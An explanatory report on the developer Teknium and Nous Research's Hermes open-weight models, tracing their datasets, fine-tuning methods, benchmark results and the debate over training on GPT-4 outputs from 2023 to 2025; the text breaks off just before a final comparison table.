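# Teknium's career, from fine-tuning open models to co-founding Nous Research

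## First datasets and the start of Nous Research, 2023

Teknium is the online handle of an AI developer who co-founded Nous Research, a company that makes open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Teknium became known in 2023, when he or she began publishing training data for such models and then the models themselves, most of them under the name Hermes. Nous has since also used the name for *Hermes Agent*, a free, open-source program that people install on their own machines to let a language model use tools and carry out tasks over many steps.

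In *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) credited Teknium as the developer of the Hermes models, which he said had "an excellent reputation" and often ranked high on leaderboards. Teknium released data along with the models, so readers can follow how a few people without a laboratory's backing turned someone else's model into a useful assistant.

### LLaMA and Alpaca

Every assistant of this kind starts from a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. Training the base model is the expensive part, and hobbyists can't afford it. In February 2023, Meta released a family of base models called LLaMA to researchers. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times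 its size.

Hobbyists soon had LLaMA running at home. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists a simple installer on 12 March and, a day later, a version running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word).

On the same day, a Stanford group showed how to make LLaMA follow instructions for less than $600. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors and cost under $100.

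Synthetic data consists of training examples written by another AI model, and distillation is training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Nous co-founder Karan Malhotra explained the idea on the Practical AI podcast episode *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs* (2024) by comparing it to an engineer with fifteen years' experience who teaches a newcomer only the essentials. The newcomer gets to work quickly, but without the expert's foundation.

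Alpaca showed both the benefit and the weakness of training on another model's answers. In a blind comparison, its five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had built the model themselves. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania and made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. Since Alpaca copied text-davinci-003 so closely, the obvious next step was to train on answers from a better model.

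### GPTeacher

Teknium's better teacher was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The GPTeacher repository, a collection of examples that GPT-4 wrote, dates from 2 April. As Teknium explained under the name teknium1 (2023), in *GPTeacher*, most of the prompts were adaptations of Stanford's. The collection has four parts:

- General-Instruct, about 20,000 examples. It reuses many of Alpaca's seed prompts and adds material that Alpaca had little of, such as logic puzzles, wordplay and answers that set out their reasoning.
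- Roleplay-Instruct, in which the model takes on a character, real or fictional. A second version was two and a half times as large and included simulated conversations.
- Code-Instruct, about 5,350 programming tasks in various languages.
- Toolformer, examples of using a fixed set of tools, among them web search, Python, a terminal and Wikipedia.

Each record has three fields, following Alpaca's format. The example on the left below comes from the copy of Stanford's data on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. The example on the right is invented to show a record that uses the input field.

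| Field | Record from the Alpaca data | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Give three tips for staying healthy. | Solve the equation and explain each step. |
| Input | (empty) | 3x + 5 = 20 |
| Output | Three numbered tips, on diet, exercise and sleep | Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15. Divide by 3 to get x = 5. |

During fine-tuning, a script joins the fields into one text under fixed headings, and the model learns to produce the output from the rest. After training on thousands of these records, it responds to new instructions in the same way. teknium1 pointed out that because GPTeacher kept Stanford's three fields, anyone who already had a script for training Alpaca could use it on GPTeacher.

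A model that writes thousands of tasks repeats itself, so Teknium also supplied filtered versions of most of the datasets, with similarity cut-offs from 60% to 90%. A lower cut-off removes more near-duplicates. Teknium went through many versions of the prompts, saved only the last and did not expect to publish it, so nobody else can regenerate the data exactly.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft also trained models on GPT-4's output. For *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, they had GPT-4 write 52,000 examples in English and Chinese, and found that LLaMA models trained on them handled new tasks better than models trained on earlier systems' answers. This is better evidence for using GPT-4 data than anything Teknium had published at that point, because the researchers compared the two kinds of data directly. The Microsoft examples later went into the Hermes training mix.

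### GPT4-x-Vicuna and the first Hermes

Malhotra, who appears on the model cards (the pages that describe each model) as Karan4D, had come up with the same plan. He told Practical AI that he had noticed the Stanford team used a weaker OpenAI model, and thought GPT-4 answers, though more expensive, would probably give a better result. He was then working with Open Assistant, a volunteer project under the non-profit LAION, and had access to some computing power. He came across Teknium on Twitter, who was building a GPT-4-only dataset in the same format. Malhotra contacted him and proposed that they pool the data and train a model.

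The result was GPT4-x-Vicuna. The upload history of Nous Research's *GPT4-x-Vicuna-13b-fp16* (2023) runs from 6 to 13 May, with entries by both Teknium and Malhotra. They started from LMSYS's *Vicuna*, a LLaMA model that a research group had already fine-tuned on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. On the card, Teknium writes that they trained the model on about 180,000 instructions, all from GPT-4 and with refusals to do what the user asked removed, in five passes through the data on eight A100s. The card credits Teknium for GPTeacher and the second roleplay dataset, karan4d and huemin for the Nous Research Instruct dataset, and nlpxucan for WizardLM. It lists Redmond AI as the sponsor of the computing, while Malhotra remembered processors that came through Open Assistant, and both may have contributed.

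Malhotra called the model "okay". It had inherited habits from Vicuna, including ChatGPT's refusals, which the cleaned data had not removed. The two decided to train on plain LLaMA instead. Teknium uploaded the resulting model on 3 June 2023, two months after GPTeacher, according to the file history of Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b* (2023).

The card for Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b* describes training on over 300,000 instructions, nearly all generated by GPT-4, for more than 50 hours on eight A100s. That is at least 400 processor-hours, compared with Alpaca's 24. At the prices the Stanford team paid, the computing would have cost about $1,700 or less, which was still cheap by the standards of the field. Nous names Teknium and Karan4D as leaders of the fine-tuning and data selection, Redmond AI as sponsor and Huemin Art as a collaborator. It thanks three other developers (winglian,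 erhartford and main_horse) for help with training problems, and lists the many outside datasets with their makers. Most of the training data was other people's published work, which Teknium and Malhotra had selected and combined with their own.

Eight months after the release, Malhotra gave Practical AI a much lower figure for the data. He said he could not recall the exact number, but that they had created at least 50,000 GPT-4 examples, maybe 100,000. The card is more reliable for the total, since Nous wrote it at the time and itemised the sources. But Malhotra may have been thinking only of the examples that the two of them and their friends had made. *OpenHermes-7B*, a later card by teknium, supports this reading. It describes a set of 242,000 entries as the Nous-Hermes mix without its two private datasets. Subtracting that from 300,000 leaves about 58,000 private examples, and adding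 the general and code parts of GPTeacher brings the figure to roughly 83,000. This is within Malhotra's range, though the estimate is rough because the filtering may have changed between the two models.

Nous Research wrote that the model "rivals GPT-3.5-turbo", which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, but the model card gives no GPT-3.5 scores for comparison. Nous did publish results on seven multiple-choice tests that the GPT4All project used to rank open models, reporting first place on four and second on a fifth. These tests measure knowledge and common sense, but not the quality of long answers, which was one of the strengths Nous advertised.

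The high scores made people suspicious. Malhotra recalled strangers accusing the pair of training on the test questions, and said that they did not know what benchmarks were at the time. He was probably exaggerating, because the card mentions a benchmark the team had already run on GPT4-x-Vicuna. Even if the pair did not intend to train on test questions, the data could have contained some, because GPT-4 may well have seen public test questions and could have reproduced some of them among hundreds of thousands of examples. Nous reported no check for overlap.

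### A name, then a group

Before Nous Research was a company, its name, from the Greek word for intellect, was a label for a collaboration. Malhotra told Practical AI that the group was only two people when others asked to join, so they opened a private server on Discord, the chat platform. It grew from about ten members to around 40, who ranged from teenagers not yet at university to engineers at large technology companies and mostly knew one another by a handle and a profile picture. Members chose among data synthesis, training, agents and simulation, and several started their own model series or research projects.

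Hermes became Teknium's project within this group. Malhotra said that he had not worked on the series since the first model and that Teknium had made it almost alone, apart from the open datasets it used. On OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing ones, he said that Nous gave its models away and had no plans to profit from those trained on GPT-4's answers. This policy did not settle whether the terms allowed the training.

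### The same data on Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta replaced LLaMA with Llama 2, and Nous repeated the Hermes training on the new 13-billion-parameter base. Featherless, a hosting company, lists *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b* (2023) as published on 20 July. Nous Research's model card lists Teknium and Emozilla, another member of the group, as leaders, and Karan4D and Huemin Art as collaborators. Redmond AI again paid for the computing, and winglian helped with the training.

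Nous deliberately kept the dataset exactly as it was, so that users would get the old Hermes, only more capable. This makes the pair of models a useful experiment, close to one in which only the base changes. On the seven GPT4All tests the average rose from 68.8 to 70.0:

| Test | What it asks for | Hermes on LLaMA | Hermes on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 50.9 | 52.1 |
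| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| BoolQ | yes or no, from a passage | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| HellaSwag | the likeliest continuation | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA | applying science facts | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| WinoGrande | what a word refers to | 71.9 | 71.3 |

More than half of the gain comes from BoolQ, the only test on which the difference is clearly larger than the statistical error. Two of the scores went down slightly.

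Nous also reported gains on two harder collections, from 0.328 to 0.3657 on BigBench, a set of reasoning puzzles, and from 0.354 to 0.372 on AGIEval, which draws on admission exams such as the SAT and LSAT. Nous seems to have swapped the two names in its summary, because the individual scores on the card average 0.372 for BigBench and 0.3657 for AGIEval. The older figures may have the same error, but both scores rise either way. The scores were still low, and when the model had to keep track of seven shuffled objects, it chose correctly 14% of the time, no better than guessing among seven options.

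Since the data stayed the same, better examples cannot explain the improvement. The most likely cause is the base model, which would mean that fine-tuners made part of their progress without extra work whenever Meta released something stronger. Malhotra said, "We wouldn't be here without Meta." But Nous also changed one training setting, raising the sequence length, the longest stretch of text the model handles at once in training, from 2,000 tokens to 4,096. With the shorter limit, the ends of long examples may never have reached the model. Most of the test questions are short, so this probably mattered less than the new base, though Nous published no run that tested the two changes separately.

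### The a16z grant

Until this point the work had depended on a sponsor's processors and unpaid time. On 30 August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced grants for open-source AI developers. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) described the money as grants, not investments, so that recipients could continue their work without pressure to earn a return. They gave the cost of processors as a main reason for the grants, since even fine-tuning needs considerable computing power.

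The first round had eight recipients. In *Import AI 339*, Clark (2023) lists projects including a synthetic data pipeline for training language models and the development of new fine-tuned models, which fairly describes what Teknium and Nous were doing. Clark saw the programme as a move in a "culture war" over whether AI is safer under central control or widely distributed, with a16z supporting wide release.

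Teknium confirmed the support two weeks later in the model card for OpenHermes-7B, thanking a16z "for sponsoring my work" without naming a sum. Featherless' *OpenHermes-7B* (2023) listing dates the model to 14 September.

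## The OpenHermes and Hermes 2 models, 2023 to 2024

OpenHermes-7B was the first Hermes model whose training data anyone could inspect. The original Nous-Hermes mix included two private datasets, Nous-Instruct and PDACTL. Malhotra told Practical AI that the group wanted to offer everyone a Hermes model trained without its unpublished data. Teknium removed both datasets, kept the rest of the mix, and released OpenHermes under a personal account instead of Nous's.

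### An open mix without refusals

The model card by teknium lists the sources of the 242,000 entries, most of them written by GPT-4, but gives no count for each:

- GPTeacher, Teknium's own collection (the general, code and both roleplay parts)
- WizardLM's 70,000-entry set of instructions, by the WizardLM team and nlpxucan
- Airoboros GPT-4 version 1.0, by Jon Durbin
- Camel-AI's sets on specialist subjects
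- CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks by Sahil2801
- GPT4-LLM and Unnatural Instructions, both credited to Microsoft

Teknium then removed OpenAI refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" answers. This kind of filtering can also remove useful content. For example, when asked which of two novels is better, GPT-4 might reply that as an AI it has no opinions, then compare them anyway. A search for stock phrases would catch that entry, and deleting it would also remove the comparison.

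Without the filtering, the new model would also learn to refuse requests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Malhotra said Hermes was meant to keep GPT-4's understanding of a topic but leave out the safety training, so that users could discuss things OpenAI's model might reject.

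Teknium also made the training logs public and trained a 13-billion-parameter version on Llama 2. Comparing this version with Nous-Hermes, which had the same base model, gives a rough idea of how much the private data had helped. Over four collections of tests, Nous-Hermes averaged 48.54 and OpenHermes 47.17. Four-fifths of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where Nous-Hermes scored 50.38 and OpenHermes 46.01. The private examples seem to have helped a little, though the filtering or training settings may also have differed.

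### Mistral 7B and ChatML

OpenHermes 2 came out on 16 October 2023, according to Ollama (2023), a program for running models at home. Its training data had grown to 900,000 entries, and its base model was now Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. In *OpenHermes 2*, Teknium reported an average score of 51.42 on the same four collections, higher than that of the 13-billion-parameter OpenHermes, which was about twice the size. Teknium had changed the base model, the data and the format together, so the scores can't show which change helped most.

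The new format was ChatML, which OpenAI used for its own models. Alpaca's format holds one instruction and one answer, with no separate place for a rule that should apply to a whole conversation. ChatML marks the start and end of every turn and labels each turn as system, user or assistant. The system turn comes first and contains the system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules.

One of Teknium's sample system prompts tells the model to play Edward Elric, the hero of the manga *Fullmetal Alchemist*, who knows nothing of the real world. If the user later asks about the Eiffel Tower, the model should answer as if it had never heard of it. The system prompt is still at the top of the text the model reads, labelled to separate it from the user's requests.

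The labels alone would not achieve this, so Teknium also trained the model to use system prompts for instructions that span many turns, and announced that system prompts were "now a thing that matters!" The model card has sample conversations but no measurement of how reliably the model followed such instructions. ChatML also let developers who had written software for OpenAI's service switch to Hermes with few changes.

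### Does code help with other tasks?

Version 2.5 followed on 2 November. According to Ollama, Teknium had added about 100,000 programming examples, for a new total of 1,000,000 examples. Teknium estimated that 7 to 14% of the data was code. Teknium had originally planned a coding model, but noticed that the code seemed to improve the model in general and settled for a mix that favoured general ability.

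The table compares the two versions. The last column comes from *CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*, in which the data-tools company Argilla reported its own scores for Teknium's model.

| Test | OpenHermes 2 | OpenHermes 2.5 | Argilla's scores for 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 43 | 50.7 | not given |
| GPT4All | 72.68 | 73.12 | 72.99 |
| AGIEval | 39.77 | 43.07 | 42.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.92 | 53.04 | 52.99 |
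| BigBench | 42.30 | 40.96 | 40.94 |
| Average without HumanEval | 51.42 | 52.55 | 52.42 |

In *OpenHermes 2.5*, Teknium mistakenly gives the average as 52.38, but the four scores average 52.55. The gain is therefore 1.13 points, slightly more than the 0.96 on the card. Argilla's figures are all within about a third of a point of Teknium's, so the scores themselves look sound.

It is harder to say what caused these changes. Training on more code would be expected to raise the HumanEval score, though the test has only 164 problems and the model solved about 13 more of them. Glaive, which also sponsored the work, ran that test. The general gains are uneven. Nearly two-thirds of the AGIEval improvement comes from two parts of the LSAT, logical reasoning and reading comprehension, and the TruthfulQA gain is within statistical error. On BigBench, two of the eighteen tasks account for more than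 the whole net loss. One asks when a person could have done something, given their schedule for the day, and the other asks which shape a line of drawing code produces. The drop on the second is surprising for a model trained on extra code.

Teknium called the effect of code on other skills potentially the most interesting finding from the training. But version 2.5 had more data as well as more code, and Teknium published no run with 100,000 extra examples of something else, which might have shown the same gains. The result is only a reasonable hint that code helps with careful reading and logic.

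### The dataset after its release

Teknium released the full dataset around 1 February 2024, three months after the model. Willison described it that day as a 2-gigabyte file with over a million examples, including some longer conversations.

Other researchers soon tested the OpenHermes dataset. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) compares versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on several open datasets. The OpenHermes version consistently performed best, although it still fell short of GPT-3.5. This is stronger evidence for Teknium's choice of examples than the model cards, because every dataset was tested on the same base model and the testers had no stake in Hermes.

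The most influential use of the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset, which Teknium had probably not planned, was in choosing web pages to train base models from scratch. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier, a small program that learns to sort texts into two groups, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5 and from popular posts on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. They then used the classifier to score pages from an enormous crawl of the web and kept the top 10%.

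A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the surviving pages scored 41.0 on the group's main measure, an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores zero. When the good examples were Wikipedia, books and popular web pages instead, the best score was 37.5. Li and colleagues tested OpenHermes and the Reddit posts together, so the 3.5-point gain can't be attributed to OpenHermes alone. They also found that a base model trained on pages selected this way did not gain less from later fine-tuning.

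*GneissWeb* (2025) reused the same classifier alongside one of its own, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes it as fast and effective. However, the filter has a bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found well-written text among the pages that such a classifier ranked lowest. The classifier had probably learned to give low scores to news articles because they don't look like answers to questions.

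### Larger bases and preference training

Meanwhile Nous had trained larger base models on the 1,000,000 entries, under the name Nous Hermes 2. The file history of Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B* (2023) dates the first of these to late December. Its base, Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, has nearly five times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. The model's card lists higher scores than OpenHermes 2.5 on all four collections, with an average of 58.33. Most of the improvement came from the stronger base, as it had with the move to Llama 2 earlier in the year.

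Nous followed with a version built on Mixtral 8x7B on 16 January 2024, according to OpenRouter's *Nous* (2024) listing. Mixtral is a Mistral AI model made of several "expert" parts, and it uses only some of them for any given token. Nous released one form trained only with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. A second form added direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the preferred one.

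DPO needs a prompt, a good answer, a bad answer and a frozen copy of the model from before the training. For each pair, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the frozen copy's probability of giving the same answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 2 and lowers that of the bad one by 1, the bracket becomes 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.55. The model improves by widening the gap between the good and bad answers, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good answers.

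Malhotra said that people seemed to prefer the DPO version, and that such methods can give a model a general attitude or teach it to refuse. Argilla's experiment is firmer evidence, because the company started from OpenHermes 2.5 and added only preference training. It used a fairly small set of about 7,000 pairs, and the gains were mostly in truthfulness and longer conversations. The TruthfulQA score rose from 52.99 to 57.07, and scores on the other three collections rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the score for the first answer stayed at about 8.25, while the score for the follow-up rose from 7.29 to 7.56.

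In its model card, Nous Research described the DPO version of *Nous Hermes 2* on Mixtral as the first model to beat Mistral AI's own fine-tuned Mixtral on average in Nous's tests. The next table compares it with the others, including the model Nous released in March.

| Model | Base | GPT4All | AGIEval | BigBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B | 73.12 | 43.07 | 40.96 | 53.04 |
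| Nous Hermes 2 | Yi-34B | 76.00 | 50.27 | 46.69 | 60.34 |
| Nous Hermes 2 DPO | Mixtral 8x7B | 75.70 | 46.05 | 49.70 | not given |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Mistral 7B | 71.19 | 44.52 | 41.65 | 59.11 |

### Function calling in Hermes 2 Pro

Featherless' *Hermes 2 Pro Mistral 7B* (2024) listing gives 11 March as the publication date of Hermes 2 Pro. Nous made it with a developer called interstellarninja and the company Fireworks.AI, using a cleaned version of the OpenHermes 2.5 data and a new set of examples for function calling. This is a way for a model to ask other software to do something, such as look up a share price. The example in Nous Research's *Hermes 2 Pro Mistral 7B* works like this:

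1. The developer describes the available functions in the system prompt. Here there is one, which fetches financial data for a company's stock symbol.
2. The user asks for the data on Tesla.
3. The model writes the function's name and the symbol TSLA between two tags, in JSON, a text format that programs can read.
4. The developer's program finds the tags, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation under a new role called "tool".
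5. The model reads the result and answers in ordinary language.

The model doesn't run functions itself, so it has to write each call exactly right. Nous reported 84% accuracy on a test of JSON answers. For function calling, the model card gives 90% in one place and 91% in another. The function-calling questions came from Fireworks.AI, and Nous repaired some that were impossible to solve. Nous published both test sets.

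Step 5 can also go wrong, judging by the printed example. The tool returns a market value of about $611 billion for Tesla and a price-to-earnings ratio of 49.6, but the model's answer gives $566 billion and 42.7. Perhaps Nous combined output from two days. If not, the model did not use the data it had just received, and a test that checks only the tool call would miss the error.

The new skill did little harm to the model's other abilities. Compared with OpenHermes 2.5, Hermes 2 Pro scored about two points lower on GPT4All and higher on the other three benchmark collections, with the largest gain on TruthfulQA. Nous had also cleaned the older data, which may explain some of the gains.

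### Objections to training on GPT-4's answers

In May 2023, before the first Hermes model was released, Gudibande and colleagues argued that training open models on the output of proprietary ones was a "false promise". They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the results with ChatGPT's. The workers rated around 70% of the answers as equal or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, and when ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% for plain LLaMA. Nearly all its answers sounded authoritative, whether or not they were right.

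This explains why user enthusiasm is weak evidence of quality for any model of this kind, Hermes included. It casts less doubt on the benchmark scores, since a confident tone doesn't help on a multiple-choice test. Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked much better. The same LLaMA rose from 20 to 27 after training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the test. The HumanEval gain from added code fits that pattern.

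"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" mainly recommended building better base models, and the Hermes results mostly support this, as the largest gains came with new bases. Fine-tuning probably gave Hermes little new knowledge, but it made the base model's knowledge easier to use and added skill in areas with many training examples. The paper's experiments are also old now, and they covered only LLaMA and GPT-2 base models and at most 150 million tokens of training data.

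OpenAI banned building competing models from its outputs. Malhotra said that Nous gave its models away, and he doubted that any company would enforce such a ban. He thought the large developers had probably trained on copyrighted text themselves and would have to disclose their records in court. As an example, he said that Google's chatbot Bard had told users OpenAI made it, and that OpenAI had taken no legal action. This was his own opinion, and he advised against selling a model trained on GPT-4's answers.

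This argument addresses the risk of a lawsuit but doesn't show that the training was allowed. Giving the models away is also a partial answer, because Teknium released OpenHermes 2.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and Malhotra was happy for others to build products on Nous's models. The better reply was his plan to learn the techniques on GPT-4 and then apply them to a teacher model whose terms permit such training. He believed that Mistral's models already qualified.

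Malhotra responded to the suspicion of training on benchmark questions by saying that the pair had not known what benchmarks were. He was talking about the first model, and the same defence could not apply to OpenHermes, for which Teknium published pages of scores. Teknium called the filtering of the later datasets "extensive" but described no search for test questions. Argilla's matching scores don't show that the training data was free of them, because a model that had memorised the answers would get the same scores whoever tested it.

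To check properly whether test questions in their training data had raised their scores, Li and colleagues searched their web data for questions from two popular tests, deleted the matches and trained again. The scores did not fall. Nobody at Nous reported doing this for Hermes, but after February 2024 anyone could search the OpenHermes data for test questions, which had been impossible with the private parts of the original mix.

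## Hermes 3, Hermes 4 and the approach to refusals, 2024 to 2025

Teknium is first author of the technical reports on Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which a team at Nous made in 2024 and 2025. The reports cover post-training, the training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. Leading post-training involves many decisions, including which examples to keep, when to stop training and which trained version to release.

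### Hermes 3

The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes three models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Jeffrey Quesnelle, Nous's chief executive, appears in the earlier model cards as Emozilla. The team built the dataset of about 390 million tokens between March and August 2024. General instructions make up 61% of it, and much of the rest targets known weaknesses of older Hermes models, including specialist subjects, mathematics and role-play. Code makes up only 4.5%, compared with the 7 to 14% Teknium had estimated for OpenHermes 2.5, though some of the Hermes 3 code may be counted in other categories.

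Responses make up 69% of the tokens, and the model learns only from these. For example, when the task is to summarize a long article, the model receives the article as input but is trained only to predict the summary. The team again removed refusals, badly formatted answers and conversations with empty turns, and gave priority to text from the strongest models.

The team trained for four passes through the data and ran tests after each. The 70B model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 76.5 after the first pass to 86.6 after the fourth, while its average on the seven GPT4All tests fell from 76.9 to 73.6, almost entirely in the last pass. The team kept the version from the third pass, which had the best combined score.

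The team then tried DPO, the preference training that Nous had used on Mixtral. It helped the 8B model slightly, raising TruthfulQA from 56.4 to 58.7 and AGIEval from 40.2 to 41.3, though BigBench fell from 44.6 to 43.0. The gains on the larger models were negligible, so Nous released those without it. To save memory, the team had trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. A researcher at the non-profit laboratory Ai2 expected this shortcut to reduce performance somewhat, in a post written just after the release for the newsletter Interconnects, *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"*. The result may therefore not hold for a large model when DPO trains all its parameters.

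### Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant

Meta had made its own assistant, Llama 3.1 Instruct, from the same base models. Comparing it with Hermes 3 therefore comes close to comparing the two companies' post-training. These are some of the scores that Teknium and colleagues report for the largest models:

| Test | What it asks for | Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | admission exams | 61.84 | 58.60 |
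| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 69.45 | 66.04 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 44.84 | 42.66 |
| IFEval | instructions a program can check | 84.87 | 87.09 |
| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | 30.85 | 35.98 |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult academic questions | 54.14 | 63.51 |

Hermes scored higher on nine of the seventeen tests, but never by more than 3.4 points, while Llama led by more than nine points on MMLU-Pro. The team had also used ten of the tests, including AGIEval, to decide which version of each model to keep. Picking the best of four versions by a test slightly inflates the score on that test. Llama scored higher on both MMLU-Pro and MATH, which the team did not use to choose versions.

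The Llama scores in the table are lower than those Meta published. Interconnects first faulted Nous's documentation, but withdrew the criticism because Nous had stated its method clearly. The gap came from a difference between the public testing software and Meta's internal version. In Ai2's own tests of the 8B model, Hermes scored substantially below Llama 3.1 Instruct and did best on IFEval and a set of reasoning puzzles. Ai2 and Nous were still discussing how to run the tests the same way. On this evidence, Hermes 3 was at best about as capable as Meta's assistant, and people who chose it probably did so for how it behaved.

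The newsletter also complained that Nous had not published the training data. Nous Research dates the release of the Hermes 3 dataset to 11 July 2025, eleven months after the models.

### DeepHermes 3

By early 2025 the strongest models were "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. This helps with mathematics and code but wastes time on easy questions. Nous released its first reasoning model, *DeepHermes 3*, on 14 February 2025. Its model card describes a model based on Llama 3.1 8B that answers directly by default and reasons at length when a particular system prompt tells it to.

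Nous distilled the reasoning from R1, an open-weight model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For at least this part of the training, Nous no longer needed answers from a closed model such as GPT-4.

### Making the Hermes 4 data

Hermes 4 followed in August 2025 with the same two modes. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million samples and 19 billion tokens, nearly fifty times the size of the previous one. About 3.5 million of the samples contain reasoning. These are on average five times as long as the others, so they supply more than nine-tenths of the text. The report's nine authors are Teknium, Roger Jin, Jai Suphavadeeprasit, Dakota Mahan, Quesnelle, Joe Li, Chen Guang, Shannon Sands and Malhotra.

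Much of the new data came from DataForge, a program that turns ordinary web text into tasks with answers. One passage might go through it like this:

1. The program takes a Wikipedia article from a large collection of web pages.
2. A language model rewrites the article as another kind of text, chosen at random. In the team's example this is a rap song.
3. A model writes a task from the song. It may ask for an analysis of the song's rhetoric, with the lyrics included, or set a programming problem that the song only inspired.
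4. Another model answers, guided by a system prompt for that type of task.
5. A judge model grades the answer on points such as coherence, relevance and style. If the answer fails, the program revises it until it passes or runs out of attempts, and then throws the sample away.

Each step in DataForge declares its inputs and outputs, and the program connects any two steps where one's output matches the other's input. A new kind of task can therefore be added without redesigning the whole process. DataForge should also produce less of the repetition that Teknium had to filter out of GPTeacher, because every task starts from a different passage.

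The judge is always a different model from the one that answered, because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. Nous also trained Hermes 4 on the intermediate steps, teaching it to write tasks and grade answers as well as solve problems.

Some of the web text came from DCLM, the collection Li and colleagues built for DataComp-LM. If Nous used the filtered version, which seems likely, Teknium's OpenHermes 2.5 data had helped select web pages that Nous used to make Hermes 4.

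A judge model can approve a fluent answer that is wrong. Where a program could check the answer, the team used rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a check. It ran roughly a thousand checkers in Atropos, open-source software that Nous had released in April 2025. Among them were these:

- Instruction following. The model gets a rule such as putting every third word in French, and a program tests whether it obeyed.
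- Structured output. The model has to produce or repair a record in JSON. The record scores 1 if it loads without an error and 0 if it doesn't, with a penalty for excessive length.
- Tool use. The whole call must match the correct one. If the right call asks for the share price of TSLA and the model writes TESLA, it gets nothing.
- Internbootcamp, a collection of about 1,000 reasoning tasks. DeepHermes and larger models attempted them, and 70,000 of the successful solutions went into the data.

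The team kept several solutions to the same problem so that the model would be trained on more than one way to reach an answer. Checking the final answer can still let through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

Nous built Atropos for reinforcement learning, which updates a model according to how its outputs score. For Hermes 4, Teknium and colleagues used its checkers only to select examples, then trained the model on those by ordinary fine-tuning. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* quotes an investor, Tommy Shaughnessy, as saying that Hermes 4 "was trained on RL data", which is easy to misread as meaning that the model itself was trained by reinforcement learning.

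### Training and results

The 405B and 70B Hermes 4 models again started from Llama 3.1, and a 14B model from Alibaba's Qwen3. Training the largest took 71,616 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s, compared with 2,086 hours on the older H100 for Hermes 3 405B.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 14B model was still reasoning when it hit the limit of 40,960 tokens in 60% of cases, and so gave no answer. The team let it reason for 30,000 tokens, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and trained it on when to produce that marker. Because the training ignored the reasoning, how the model reasoned stayed almost the same. The overlong cases fell to 0.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5, but the score on the AIME'25 mathematics competition fell from 48.7 to 46.8.

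The next table compares the 405B model with two other open-weight models as they stood in August 2025, all in reasoning mode:

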